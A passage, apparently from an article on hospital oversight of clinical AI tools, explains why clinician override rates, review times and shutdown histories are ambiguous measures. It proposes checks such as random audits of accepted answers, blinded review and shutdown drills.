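| Wrong answers that clinicians overrode | 45 | 25 |
| Right answers that clinicians overrode | 5 | 25 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 150 |

Clinicians at hospital A remove most of the AI's errors. Those at hospital B correct 25 errors and introduce 25 new ones, so their review leaves the total unchanged. In the terms used for the Lahore trials, the override rate for yes-or-no answers is *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*r*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *c* and *r* are the clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Many combinations of these values produce the same 5% override rate.

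A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may have improved, clinicians may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking. A high rate is not necessarily good either, because clinicians sometimes overrule an AI that is right.

Knowing how often overrides were right helps, but it doesn't show how many errors clinicians missed. If hospital B's clinicians had overridden only the 25 wrong answers they caught, every override would have been right, but they would still have missed 125 errors. A hospital therefore also has to check a random sample of the answers that clinicians accepted.

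The hardest part is finding out whether the doctor or the AI was right. When a doctor accepts a warning of cancer, the patient has a biopsy, which usually shows whether the warning was correct, but a patient whose doctor overrides the warning may have no further tests, so a mistaken override can stay hidden for years. The hospital needs to follow up these patients, or have experts review the cases without knowing which answer came from the AI. It will also need to keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum, because a cancer missed at screening may not appear until a year or two later.

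Review time shows whether clinicians could have checked the output, but not whether they did. An experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds for an obvious scan, and a screen left open during a phone call adds minutes to the recorded time. Hospitals can learn more by comparing the time clinicians spent on wrong outputs with the time they spent on right ones, and by seeing whether either drops late in a shift or when the department is short of staff. If clinicians accept wrong outputs as quickly as right ones, they are probably not checking closely.

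If nobody has switched a tool off in three years, there may have been no need to, or staff may not know how or may fear the consequences. A hospital can find out with a drill in which the senior nurse on a night shift has to stop the tool and the ward has to work without it for an hour, with extra staff present in case something goes wrong. The drill tests both the nurse's authority to stop the tool and the ward's ability to manage without it.

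A hospital should be wary of using any of these figures to judge individuals. A radiologist who thinks a low override rate looks careless can raise it by overruling a few borderline flags each week, and one who thinks a high rate looks obstructive can lower it by accepting flags that seem wrong.
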